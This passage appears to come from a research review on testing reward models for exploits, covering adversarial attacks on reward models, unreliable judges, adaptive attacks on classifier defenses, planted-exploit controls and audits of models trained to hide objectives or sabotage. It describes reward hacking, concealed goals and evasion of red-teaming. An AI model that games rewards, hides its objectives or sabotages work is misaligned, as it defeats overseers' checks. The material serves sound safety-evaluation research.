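Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, return to the same models, inputs and range of probabilities with a technique called adaptive multilevel splitting. It breaks one very rare event into a chain of less rare ones. For rising levels $L_1<L_2<\dots<L_K$ of some score $s$, starting from $L_0=-\infty$,

$$\Pr(s\ge L_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1}).$$

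The algorithm draws a population of samples, discards those that score below a set level and replaces them with copies of the rest. It then perturbs the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes one below that level, and repeats the process with a higher level. If a tenth of the population passes each time, nine levels are enough to estimate a probability of one in a billion.

Parulekar and Liu's version samples internal activations instead of texts. Its score is the target token's lead over the most likely other token, and this lead is negative until the event occurs. They draw the activations from a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to real ones, so some of the extreme activations the algorithm reaches may not correspond to any actual text. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certification.

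To compare methods, they also needed a way to score an estimate of zero, which makes the loss used by Wu and Hilton infinite. If the true probability is $q$ and the estimate is $p$, their penalty is

$$B(q\mid p)=\int_q^p (t-q)(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite when $p$ is zero, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. At $\alpha=1.5$, an estimate ten times too low carries about the same penalty as one ten times too high. At $\alpha=2$, the low estimate's penalty is nearly five times the high one's.

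Which method did best depended on $\alpha$, which sets the relative penalty for underestimates and overestimates. When both were penalized equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized more, activation extrapolation did best because it tends to overestimate. A team deciding whether to start training would usually regret an underestimate more, so it has some reason to prefer activation extrapolation even though it is less accurate.

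In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used a similar splitting method on much larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They estimated how often prompts trigger extremely long answers, in some cases with only 200 evaluations. Their method doesn't need access to the model's internals, but it needs an explicit distribution of prompts, which they build from the vocabulary of another language model. The estimates varied substantially with the choice of that other model, so the researchers present them as reference measurements, not as rates to expect from real users.

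### Applying the methods to reward models

All of these studies estimated how often a language model behaves in some way, not how often a reward model overrates a response. Reward models should be easier to study in one respect, since their output is a single number. But confirming an exploit requires a judge, and no person can read the billions of responses needed to check an estimate of one in a billion. The experiment looks feasible with a gold reward model as the judge. A splitting algorithm could measure severity by the gap between the two reward models' scores and search for responses with progressively larger gaps. It would do poorly on exploits that have no milder versions, because it would have no intermediate responses to build on.

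The closest test on real reward models is an audit by Gui and colleagues. They used public data in which four language models had answered each question 32 times, and a reliable check showed which answers were correct. For 13 reward models and five subjects, they compared the highest-scoring eighth of answers with the average answer. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top answers were at least as good as average. The six exceptions all involved programming. One reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, did best when choosing between two programs. When it chose among 32, the share of correct choices was 5.9 percentage points lower.

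Gui and colleagues then used half of the data to predict where a lower limit on N would improve results in the other half. Given one case where the limit helped and one where it didn't, their measure rated the first as riskier 98% of the time. Ordinary ranking accuracy did almost as well, at 97%. The spread of the top scores, which requires no judge, did worse than chance, at 36%.

The poor result for scores alone makes sense, because a tail fitted to scores doesn't show whether the responses in it are good. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that best-of-N can keep improving even when scores have a heavy tail, as long as correct answers dominate it. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) fits a tail to each prompt's reward scores to decide how aggressively to select among responses. That helps with selection, but to estimate the risk of exploits,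 the team still needs a judge to look at the top responses.

### What training does to the estimates

Forecasting relies on the observed tail continuing, and low probability estimation relies on a known input distribution. Both also require the system that produces the responses to stay the same. Jones and colleagues tested only changes in the number of prompts, leaving shifts in the prompt distribution to future work.

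Even if the team samples its prompts from the training set, training will change the responses, and this can change which prompts are the worst. Suppose that for prompt A, the reference policy writes an overrated response 10% of the time, and these responses score three points above all others. For prompt B, it does so once in 10,000 responses, but the margin is ten points. Ideal training with a KL penalty of strength 1 multiplies the odds of an overrated response by $e^3$, or about 20, for A and by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, for B. Both prompts end up with an overrated response 69% of the time. Prompt B would never have been among the ten highest values that the team used for its forecast, and extending the line to more prompts would not have revealed the problem, because the forecast ranks prompts only by how often the reference policy fails and ignores how much the reward model overrates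 each failure.

An estimate of the reference policy's exploit rate can still be useful if the team limits the optimized policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, because a lower exploit rate allows a higher limit. Across the range of rates that Wu and Hilton studied, the limit that rules out an all-exploit policy rises from 11.5 to 20.7 nats. Establishing such low rates by sampling would take between 300,000 and 3 billion clean responses. But each order of magnitude of error in the estimate shifts the limit by 2.3 nats, so an error of 1.7 orders, the average in Jones and colleagues' main test, would shift it by 3.9 nats. Extrapolation is also least reliable for the heavy-tailed reward errors that make a KL penalty ineffective.

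Importance sampling is a more direct approach. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the chance of a harmful response to a single prompt by steering the model's activations to create a less safe version, sampling from that version and reweighting the results to the original. For a reward model, the natural counterpart of the less safe version is a policy already optimized against the reward model. Suppose that 5% of such a policy's responses are exploits, each 10,000 times as likely as under the reference policy. Reweighting then gives an exploit rate of 5 in a million for the reference policy. Low probability estimation is meant to estimate that rate, but a team about to train a policy should care more about the 5% rate in the optimized policy.

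## How the choice of search method and judge changes the result

One way to find out what an optimized policy would do is to train one and reward it for finding exploits. Bukharin and colleagues trained such an attacker with a method they call Adv-RM and compared it with searches of the same reward model that take less compute. The trained attacker found an exploit on every prompt, while one of the other searches, which rewrote responses in different styles, found none on 128 prompts.

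### A policy trained to attack

A policy that learns by trial and error needs quick feedback on whether each response is bad, and people are too slow to provide it. Bukharin and colleagues instead used a second reward model, trained on the same data in a different random order. Two such models usually give similar scores to familiar kinds of response, but their scores often differ on unfamiliar ones. If the target model scores a response above average and the second model scores it very low, the target's score is probably wrong.

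For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the attacker's reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x),\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $R_1$ is the target and $R_2$ the second model. The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for the reference policy's responses to that prompt, and $C$ is a penalty large enough that missing the threshold always earns less than clearing it. The researchers set $\lambda$ between 8 and 12. With $\lambda=10$ and scores measured in standard deviations from the mean, a response that scores 0.5 on the target and −2 on the second model earns 20.5. A response that scores 3 on both earns −27, so the attacker learns to stay away from responses that both models like.

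Bukharin and colleagues use disagreement between two reward models in place of a judge, which works only for unusual text. Disagreement had almost no correlation with quality, as scored by a gold reward model, for ordinary responses (−0.05), but a strong negative one for the attacker's responses (−0.70). They acknowledge that the method can miss an exploit if both reward models score it too highly.

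The target in the main comparison had 8 billion parameters and had learned from the labels of a 70-billion-parameter gold model, which also served as the judge. The table gives results for both the loose definition of an exploit and the strict one, which rules out near-ties:

| Search | Test prompts with an exploit, loose definition | Strict definition |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in another style | 0% | 0% |
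| Swapping words for synonyms | 18.8% | 0% |
| Ordinary training, continued for three times the best number of steps | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Trained attacker | 100% | 100% |

A team that had run only the style search could have used the rule of three to report, correctly, that this search succeeds on at most 2.3% of prompts, even though the reward model had an exploit for every prompt tested. More attempts per prompt would not have helped much, because small rewordings seldom change a response's quality enough for the target and the gold model to disagree about it. The style and synonym searches already made 50 attempts per prompt, while the trained attacker made only four.

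Even the trained attacker's success depended on details of its objective. On the training prompts, it met the strict definition 93% of the time. When the researchers gave the two reward models equal weight, success fell to 16%. When they removed the threshold $T(x)$, it fell to zero, probably because the attacker could then earn its reward by writing text that both models score badly, which is not an exploit. A team that left out the threshold could have run an equally large search and reported finding no exploits.

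The table also has some good news for a team that cares about the training claim. Overlong training produced strict exploits on only 1.3% of test prompts, and the policy mostly wrote good responses with quirks such as excessive formatting. The reward model had exploits everywhere, but an ordinary optimizer rarely reached them, even after three times as many steps as it needed. The attacker's 100% is therefore a poor guide to how often training would go wrong.

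### The same attack before different judges

Real reward models have no gold model to check them against. Bukharin and colleagues attacked three that ranked near the top of a public benchmark and used three judges: people, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B. The percentages are success rates under the loose definition:

| Reward model | Search | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | Trained attacker | 100% | 99% | 99% |
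| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Trained attacker | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | Trained attacker | 79% | 76% | 82% |
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | Synonym swaps | 20% | 56% | 2% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Synonym swaps | 13% | 27% | 1% |
| Nemotron 340B | Synonym swaps | 18% | 38% | 2% |

For Llama-Nemotron 70B, the reported success rate ranges from 1% to 83%, depending on the search method and the judge. The 1% figure is about one success in 128 prompts. With 50 prompts, the same search and judge would probably have produced no successes.

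Four people judged 50 samples from each method without knowing which method had produced each response. If their verdicts are right, Llama 405B detected at most about 29% of the exploits that the attacker found in Llama-Nemotron. At a 29% detection rate, the team's upper limit on the exploit rate, based on its 10,000 clean responses, would rise from 0.03% to about 0.10%.

But no single correction factor works for every reward model, because Llama 405B did as well as people on the other two. The attacker found a different weakness in each. Skywork-Gemma gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to responses without punctuation. Llama 405B may overlook gibberish buried in long text, or it may share blind spots with Llama-Nemotron because both derive from Llama models. The experiment can't separate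 these explanations. Either way, a team would need to know what kind of exploit it was looking for to judge how reliable its judge was.

The scoring rule also affects the result. An AI judge had to prefer the same response in both orders of presentation, and an inconsistent verdict counted as no exploit. This protects against a judge that favors whichever response comes first, but it also makes a reward model look safer when the judge is inconsistent. DeepSeek-R1 erred in the other direction on synonym swaps, counting far more successes than people did, possibly because people could call two responses equally good. Overcounting wastes a team's time, but undercounting can lead the team to conclude that there are no exploits when some exist.

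Tests of chat models suggest the same weakness. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared AI judges' ratings with human labels on responses that attackers had obtained from such models. Judges that did well on ordinary validation data did not reliably do well on these responses, and individual judges' scores had no consistent relation to human ratings. A team that measures its judge's accuracy on ordinary responses will therefore tend to overestimate how many exploits the judge would catch in a search.

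### What a clean result after patching predicted

Bukharin and colleagues also used the exploits to patch reward models, and after two rounds the attack stopped working. They labeled the data without human annotators by marking an ordinary response as better than each exploit.

They then trained policies against the patched model, so their work shows what followed a clean result. With human preference data, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the gold-model experiments, it reached a higher final score with little reward hacking. Its best score improved only slightly, so the main benefit was that training could continue longer before quality fell.

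The failed attack was thus associated with safer training, but it did not predict that training would stay safe however many steps it ran. The experiment also compares patched models with unpatched ones, so it can't show how much we learn from a failed attack if we already know the model was patched. A reward model that resisted the attack without having trained on attack responses might behave differently. To measure the predictive value of a failed attack, researchers would need to run training against many reward models, only some of which had resisted the attack.

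The judges are another reason for caution. DeepSeek-R1, Llama 405B and the Llama-Nemotron reward model judged policy quality. Llama 405B had missed most of the exploits that people saw in Llama-Nemotron, and Llama-Nemotron had given those exploits high scores. A policy that drifted toward the same flaw could still have scored well with both.

There is also some evidence that the patches were narrow. Adding more than about 1,000 attack responses made the resulting policies worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to the responses being too alike. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested how well patches carry over from one attack to another. They trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model against several attacks at once. Then they edited bad responses until these outscored good ones, or inserted unrelated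 sentences into good responses to see whether the score rose:

| Attack | Success before patching | Success after patching |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting an unrelated sentence | 2.33% | 0.03% |
| Scrambling letters and words | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Swapping tokens with the help of gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Swapping words that a language model suggests | 99.3% | 97.0% |

The same patched model appears to resist almost every attack in one row and almost none in another. The rows are not quite comparable, because an inserted sentence succeeded if it raised the score at all, while an edited response had to outscore a better one. No judge checked whether the edited responses were still bad. In one of the paper's examples, word swaps turned the end of a harmful answer into a muddled warning that such content is illegal, which some judges would consider an improvement. The 97% is therefore an upper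 limit on how often the attack found a real exploit.

The size of the search made as much difference as the method. Tamber and colleagues also patched a retriever, a model that scores how relevant a document is to a search query. The same search method succeeded 9% of the time when it scored up to about 8,000 edited versions of each document, and 78% of the time when it scored up to about 131,000. Someone who ran only the smaller search might have concluded that the patch stopped about nine out of ten attacks.

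Training against a vulnerable reward model can still succeed. Tamber and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against an unpatched reward model of the same size, and an AI judge preferred its answers to the original policy's by 55.5% to 39.2%, with the rest tied. A policy trained against a patched reward model beat the one trained against the unpatched model by 46.3% to 42.6%. This gain was statistically significant but small compared with the differences in attack success.

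Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for exploits without a second reward model, using the target's own scores to steer a language model toward responses that the target misjudges. Retraining on these failures improved robustness by 35% to 45% on average. Because the search does not rely on disagreement between reward models, it could in principle find errors that two of them share.

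### A search that failed where training succeeded

In Bukharin and colleagues' comparison, the attack found far more exploits than ordinary training did, but training can also find more than an attack. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) applied three levels of pressure to process reward models that grade mathematical reasoning. These models score each step of a solution instead of the whole response.

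The lowest-level test edited solutions without optimizing anything. Rewording a solution usually changed its score by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Inserting a false assumption lowered the score by 0.78 on average for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by only 0.15 for a Skywork model of the same size. A team judging by this test would choose the Qwen model.

The researchers next used the models' gradients to look for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The average score from a small Skywork model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 0.24 to 0.95, while the larger Skywork model's average rose only from 0.29 to 0.35. The Qwen model's average fell from 0.66 to 0.44 with 100 tokens, and Tiwari and colleagues describe the model as resisting optimization entirely. These averages come from only eight solutions per model, but the pattern matched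 the first test.

Then they trained a policy against the Qwen model with ordinary reinforcement learning. Its reward reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 steps, but its accuracy was 0%. The policy had learned to write only one sentence, saying that it would solve the problem step by step. The Qwen model checks for the first wrong step and scores a solution by its worst step, so a response without any mathematics contains nothing to penalize.

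The gradient search had more access than the training run because it could use the model's internal weights. But it could only add tokens to a flawed solution, and the flawed step, which stayed in place, kept the score down. Training, by contrast, could delete the mathematics altogether. The search was correct that the outputs it could produce contained no exploit, but the exploit lay outside them.

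Training also exploited the small Skywork model, though less crudely. The reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. To find out what the policy had learned, the researchers reworded its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47, compared with 0.25 for the untrained policy, so style accounted for 43% of the gain. The low accuracy is weaker evidence of exploitation than it appears, because the policy had only 1.5 billion parameters and the problems came from a difficult mathematics competition, so even a perfect reward model might not have taught it much. These limits don't explain the Qwen result, because in that run the policy stopped attempting the problems.

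A brief pilot run would have made the Qwen model's exploit obvious to anyone who read the output. Tiwari and colleagues therefore recommend testing reward models with reinforcement learning before using them.

### Gibberish that random sampling misses

Optimization can also find exploits in text that no sensible policy would write. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) studied two 8-billion-parameter reward models, one of which ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They first scored strings of random tokens and compared the scores with those of GPT-5 answers to the same prompts. None of the random strings scored higher than the GPT-5 answer on the top-ranked model, and 1% did on the other.

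The researchers then trained attackers by reinforcement learning, using only the reward model's scores. A fixed transformation turned whatever the attacker wrote into meaningless text before the reward model scored it. In two versions of this attack, 97.6% and 100% of the 800 responses scored higher than the GPT-5 answer on the top-ranked model, as did 97.9% and 92.9% on the other. The average scores on the top-ranked model were 33.6 and 43.8, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers and −3.4 for random strings.

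The transformation alone achieved very little. Before training, the attacker that later reached a 100% success rate beat GPT-5 with only 9 of its 800 responses. If a team had tried random gibberish without optimizing it and found no problem, its result would have looked reasonable because it had examined the right kind of text, but it would have missed nearly all the exploits.

A limit on response length can also hide an exploit. In one version of the attack, the first 1,792 tokens of the responses scored about 7 on average, well below GPT-5's answers. With the full 2,048 tokens, the average rose above 30. A search with a shorter limit than the training run could therefore miss exploits that appear only in long responses.

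These attacks show that a highly ranked reward model can contain extreme exploits, but they are weak evidence about ordinary training. The researchers scrambled the policy's text, which ordinary training does not do, and applied no KL penalty. In ordinary training, a policy that starts from fluent language would have to reach the gibberish through its own rare mistakes. Such text, like the token string Kwa and colleagues found, may be so improbable under the reference policy that a KL penalty keeps training away from it.

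### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers who tried to protect image classifiers learned years ago that a failed attack can be weak evidence of robustness. The attacks search for adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the classifier gets them wrong. Most attacks follow the gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error.

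In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from a leading machine learning conference. Seven of them made the gradient useless, for example through operations that have no gradient or through random changes to the image. Standard attacks failed against these defenses even though adversarial examples still existed. The researchers replaced the operations that blocked the gradient with smooth approximations when computing it, and averaged over the random changes. Their attacks reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven defenses and partially broke the seventh.

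One defense that held up was a classifier trained on examples from a strong attack. It still classified 47% of attacked images correctly, and Athalye and colleagues found nothing that contradicted the original claims about it. This somewhat supports the kind of patching Bukharin and colleagues did, although the defense gave limited protection against other kinds of distortion.

After 2018, nearly everyone who proposed a defense tested it with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for that defense. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all 13 of the recent defenses they examined, almost all of which had passed such tests. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. Many of the original testers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense, without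 asking what would break their own. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate the design of adaptive attacks, because each defense requires its own. They also found that training against a weak attack gives no resistance to stronger ones.

Papers from 2025 again found that defenses that withstood one attack could fail against another. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that a defense based on image compression kept 78.8% accuracy under a standard gradient attack but 1.0% under one adapted to the defense, though another defense in the same tests held up well. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports attack success rates above 90% against most of the language model defenses it tested, where the original papers had reported rates near zero.

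The history of broken image-classifier defenses is a strong reason to distrust the claim that a reward model has no exploits, and a good reason to worry about a reward model that outsiders can attack. It is weaker evidence against the claim that ordinary training won't find exploits. Defenders of image classifiers were making worst-case claims against experts who studied each defense. An ordinary training run involves no such expert, and when Bukharin and colleagues ran training for too long, it found little compared with their attacker.

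Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack is malfunctioning, and most have counterparts in reward model searches. A larger search should find at least as much as a smaller one, guided search should beat random sampling, and an attack with no restrictions should always succeed. By these standards, the gradient search on the Qwen model should have raised suspicion, because it was supposed to increase the score but ended well below the starting point. Tiwari and colleagues plausibly explained this by how the model combines step scores, but a malfunctioning search would have produced much the same result.

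### Comparing a search with the training run

A search supports the training claim to the extent that it could have found whatever training will find. Adv-RM is a good example because Bukharin and colleagues report the cost of both. Their attacker trained for about 12 hours on 16 A100 graphics processors, or 192 GPU-hours, the same as an ordinary policy:

| | Adv-RM's attack | Ordinary training run |
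|---|---|---|
| Access | Scores from the target and a second reward model | Scores from the target |
| Objective | An above-average target score and a very low second score | A high target score, minus a KL penalty |
| Compute | 192 GPU-hours | 192 GPU-hours |
| Starting policy | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Prompts | The set used for RLHF | The same set |
| Outputs tried | Four responses per prompt at each step | Probably a similar number, given the same compute |

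The attack at least matches training on every row except the objective. Training would push the policy toward an exploit that both reward models overrate, but the attacker would get no reward for finding it. A clean result from Adv-RM therefore doesn't rule out such exploits. The team could narrow this gap by choosing a second reward model with different training data or a different design.

Matching the compute takes many GPU-hours. Bukharin and colleagues put the whole process at 672 GPU-hours, three times the 224 of ordinary RLHF. That total equals the time needed to train three reward models at 32 hours each, run two attacks and train one policy. The final attack, which found no exploits, would add another 192.

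The team that found no exploits in 10,000 responses used the right starting policy and may have used the right prompts, but its search had no objective, because nothing pushed the responses toward high scores. Zhang and colleagues trained their attackers on 512 scored responses per step. At that rate, a training run covers more responses in 20 steps than the team examined in total, and from the second step onward, each batch comes from a policy that has already learned from earlier scores.

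A search is at least as strong as a planned training run if it meets all of the following conditions:

- It uses the final version of the reward model, with at least as much access as training will have.
- Its objective rewards every exploit that training would reward.
- It spends at least as much compute on optimization and tries at least as many outputs.
- It starts from the same policy and uses the same prompts.
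- It allows every kind of output that training allows, including long and very short responses, and imposes no stricter KL penalty.

A search method's large advantage in one respect doesn't make up for a weakness in another. Tiwari and colleagues' gradient search had full access to the Qwen model's weights and still missed an exploit that a small policy found within 100 steps.

The simplest way to meet the conditions is to run the planned training as a pilot and continue it past the planned end. A run without a KL penalty would not be enough on its own, because it might settle on a crude exploit like the Qwen model's empty answer and never reach the subtler ones that a penalized policy would find. Because reinforcement learning involves chance, the team would also want to repeat the pilot with different random seeds, and each repeat would require another full training run.

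## Testing the search on planted exploits

A search may miss exploits even if it exactly matches the planned training run, and its results don't show how often it does. A team can measure the miss rate by running the same search on reward models it knows are exploitable. The simplest way to get these positive controls is to plant the exploits.

Someone who takes no part in the search makes 20 versions of the reward model, each with a different flaw. For example, to plant a weakness for invented precedents, they add comparisons in which a memo with invented precedents beats an honest one, retrain the model, and confirm that it now scores such memos higher. The searchers then attack all 20 versions, mixed with some sound reward models, using the same budget and judge as for the real one. They don't know which models have flaws, because people who know that an exploit exists tend to keep looking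 until they find it. Each version has only one flaw because an optimizer tends to settle on whichever exploit scores highest, so a model with 20 flaws would mostly test whether the search can find the easiest one.

Controls require a lot of compute. Bukharin and colleagues needed 32 GPU-hours to train a reward model and 192 to attack it, so 20 controls would take 4,480 GPU-hours, or 20 times as much as an ordinary RLHF run.

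### What a clean campaign is worth

The likelihood ratio of a clean random sample depends on two exploit rates. For a search that adapts to what it finds, Kaur replaces them with two rates that describe the search:

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

Here $q_1$ is the detection rate, the probability that the search reports an exploit when the reward model is exploitable. The false-alarm rate $q_0$ is the probability that it reports one when the model is sound. The number of independent campaigns, none of which reported an exploit, is $n$.

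If $q_1$ is 90% and $q_0$ is 10%, one clean campaign cuts the odds that the model is exploitable by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a random sample would need about 4,400 clean prompts to cut the odds that the failure rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by the same factor. If $q_1$ and $q_0$ are both 90%, a clean campaign is no evidence, because it is equally unlikely for either kind of model. If they are 90% and 85%, it would take at least six clean campaigns to match one from a search with rates of 90% and 10%.

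Each trial in the formula is a whole campaign. A red-teamer who sends 100 prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial, because a bad idea at the start can spoil all 100. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no knowledge of the first. Kaur considers counting prompts as trials the most likely way to misuse the formula in the evaluator's favor. With a detection rate of 85% per campaign and no false alarms, entering $n=100$ for those prompts would give a likelihood ratio below $10^{-82}$ instead of the correct 0.15.

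The false-alarm rate, $q_0$, depends on what the team means by a sound model. If it means a model without exploits, only a mistake by the judge can cause a false alarm, and carefully rechecking each reported exploit should bring $q_0$ close to zero. If it means a model that the planned training can safely use, $q_0$ may be high. Bukharin and colleagues' attacker found an exploit on every test prompt for one reward model, though ordinary training, even when run for too long, exploited that model on only 1.3% of them. Harmless models that behave oddly can also cause many false alarms. The auditors in Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) wrongly flagged all three benign models they examined. Kaur advises a team that can't measure $q_0$ to use an upper limit for it, since a higher false-alarm rate makes a clean result weaker evidence.

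### Seventeen out of twenty

Suppose the team's search finds 17 of the 20 planted exploits and then finds nothing in the real reward model. The detection rate is about 85%. If there are no false alarms, which is the most favorable assumption, the likelihood ratio is 0.15. A reader who started with 9 to 1 odds that the model is exploitable should lower them to 1.35 to 1, or from 90% to 57%, which still makes the model more likely exploitable than not. If three independent searches like this one all find nothing, the probability falls to 3%.

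Twenty controls give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. With 17 successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 62% to 97%. After one clean campaign, the reader's probability that an exploit exists would be 77% at the low end of that interval and 22% at the high end. If the reader initially treats all detection rates as equally likely and averages over the uncertainty that remains after the controls, the probability is 62% after one clean campaign and 8% after three. The figure after three is more than double what a fixed 85% detection rate would give, because repeated clean results are also evidence that the search may be worse than it looked.

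Repeating the search helps only if its misses are due to chance. Suppose that 30% of exploitable reward models have only exploits that the search cannot detect, perhaps because its judge makes the same errors as the reward model, and that all 20 planted exploits were detectable. The probability that $n$ campaigns all miss is then $0.3+0.7\times0.15^n$, which never falls below 0.3. However often the team repeats the search, the reader's odds that the reward model is exploitable stay above 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%.

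| Why the search misses exploits | Probability of an exploitable model after one clean campaign | After three | After very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, 15% of the time | 57% | 3% | Near 0% |
| It always misses the same 15% of exploits | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| It cannot see 30%, and misses 15% of the rest by chance | 78% | 73% | 73% |

The team can distinguish the first two cases by searching again for the three planted exploits it missed. If a second campaign finds most of them, the first probably missed them by chance. If several more campaigns find none, the team should change the search instead of repeating it. The planted exploits cannot reveal the third case, because none of them is of the invisible kind.

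### Audits of models with planted flaws

The closest experiments planted flaws in chat models instead of reward models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known biases of reward models and to conceal this. Four human teams then investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026).

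Three successes in four attempts are consistent with a detection rate from 19% to 99%, and all four attempts concerned the same flaw. The same people can't try again because they now know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore replaces them with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. One agent solved the same puzzle in 13% of its runs. Pooling the findings of many runs raised this to 42%, about the success rate expected from four independent runs if someone could always recognize the right answer among them.

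Auditing was harder in an open replication. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. They then rewarded the model for exploiting the biases, using a classifier to count how many each response exploited, and finally trained it to resist questioning.

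Before this last stage, automated red-teaming readily got the model to talk about the biases. Afterward, red-teaming almost never succeeded, even when the researchers told the red-teaming system what the biases were or let it write the opening of the model's replies. Two simpler methods also failed. One had the model write the user's next message, and the other had it continue a description of an assistant with strange habits. In the original experiment, these methods had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively.

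These tests counted a success only when the model mentioned the biases, and it kept exploiting them in ordinary answers about as often as before. Someone who read enough of those answers might have noticed the stray film recommendations. The result is therefore strong evidence that questioning a model can fail, but weaker evidence that a search of its behavior would fail. A reward model outputs only a score, so it can't be questioned, and a search has to look at which responses score highly. The replication also found an internal feature that was active when the model exploited a bias, but nobody tested whether the feature would have helped an auditor who didn't know about the biases.

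*AuditBench* provides much larger samples. Each of its 56 chat models has one of 14 planted habits, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and was trained not to admit it. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses about the habit in each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, so the benchmark measures detection but not false alarms.

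The investigator's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers planted the habits. Averaged over the sets of tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned a habit from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned the same 14 habits from example conversations and had the stronger training. A team that tested its search only on the easier models would have estimated a detection rate more than twice as high as the rate on the harder ones.

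Success also varied by habit. Using only ordinary chat, the investigator identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and a tendency to agree with mistaken users in 17 of 64. If the team applied the average rate of 60% to every run, it would expect three runs in a row to miss 6% of the time. The correct figure, averaged across the two habits, is 20%, and nearly all of it comes from the harder habit.

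With a different tool, the investigator found some of the habits it had missed. Using ordinary chat, it identified one model's skepticism of AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs, but it succeeded in 15 of 16 when a second AI model wrote varied passages for the target to continue. Another habit was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this habit, and tools that examine the model's internals didn't help. Having the target write the users' messages exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the imagined users claimed to work at Anthropic.

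*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) also tested for false alarms by mixing three versions of a Claude model trained to sabotage Anthropic's work with two benign versions. A human auditor, using about 2,100 transcripts from an automated agent, classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these were lost among thousands of less serious incidents when it summarized the results.

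The experiment is a useful warning to teams that automate their search, because a search can find an exploit and still return a clean result. It doesn't establish a high detection rate, because finding all three saboteurs is compatible with a rate as low as 37%. The saboteurs also weren't trained to hide what they were doing.

### Error seeding and mutation testing

Software developers can check their testing with error seeding, in which one person adds known defects to a program and others test it. Suppose the testers find 17 of 20 seeded defects and 34 genuine ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the 34 are about 85% of the genuine defects, so the program had about 40 and about six remain.

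This estimate is useless when the testers find no genuine defects, because it is then zero whether they found 19 of the seeded defects or only one. The likelihood ratio doesn't have this problem, because it depends on the share of planted flaws that the search found.

Another version of error seeding works even when testers find no genuine defects. They search until they have found all 20 seeded defects. If the program also had one genuine defect that was equally hard to find, they would miss it only if it was the last of the 21 to turn up, which has a probability of 1 in 21, or about 5%. For a reward model, the team would have to patch each planted exploit after the optimizer found it, so that the optimizer moved on to the next.

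Mutation testing makes small changes to a program, one at a time, and counts how many of the altered versions the tests reject. Each version that passes points to a gap in the tests. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, used it on a system in which AI agents write programs and prove them correct. One change swapped a proof checker's exits for accepting and rejecting. The altered checker still passed verification and printed "verified" for every proof it should have rejected. Philipp then extended the verification to cover the exits. In a separate test with seeded defects, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforce the rules on the agents leaked in six places. Philipp fixed the leaks and measured again.

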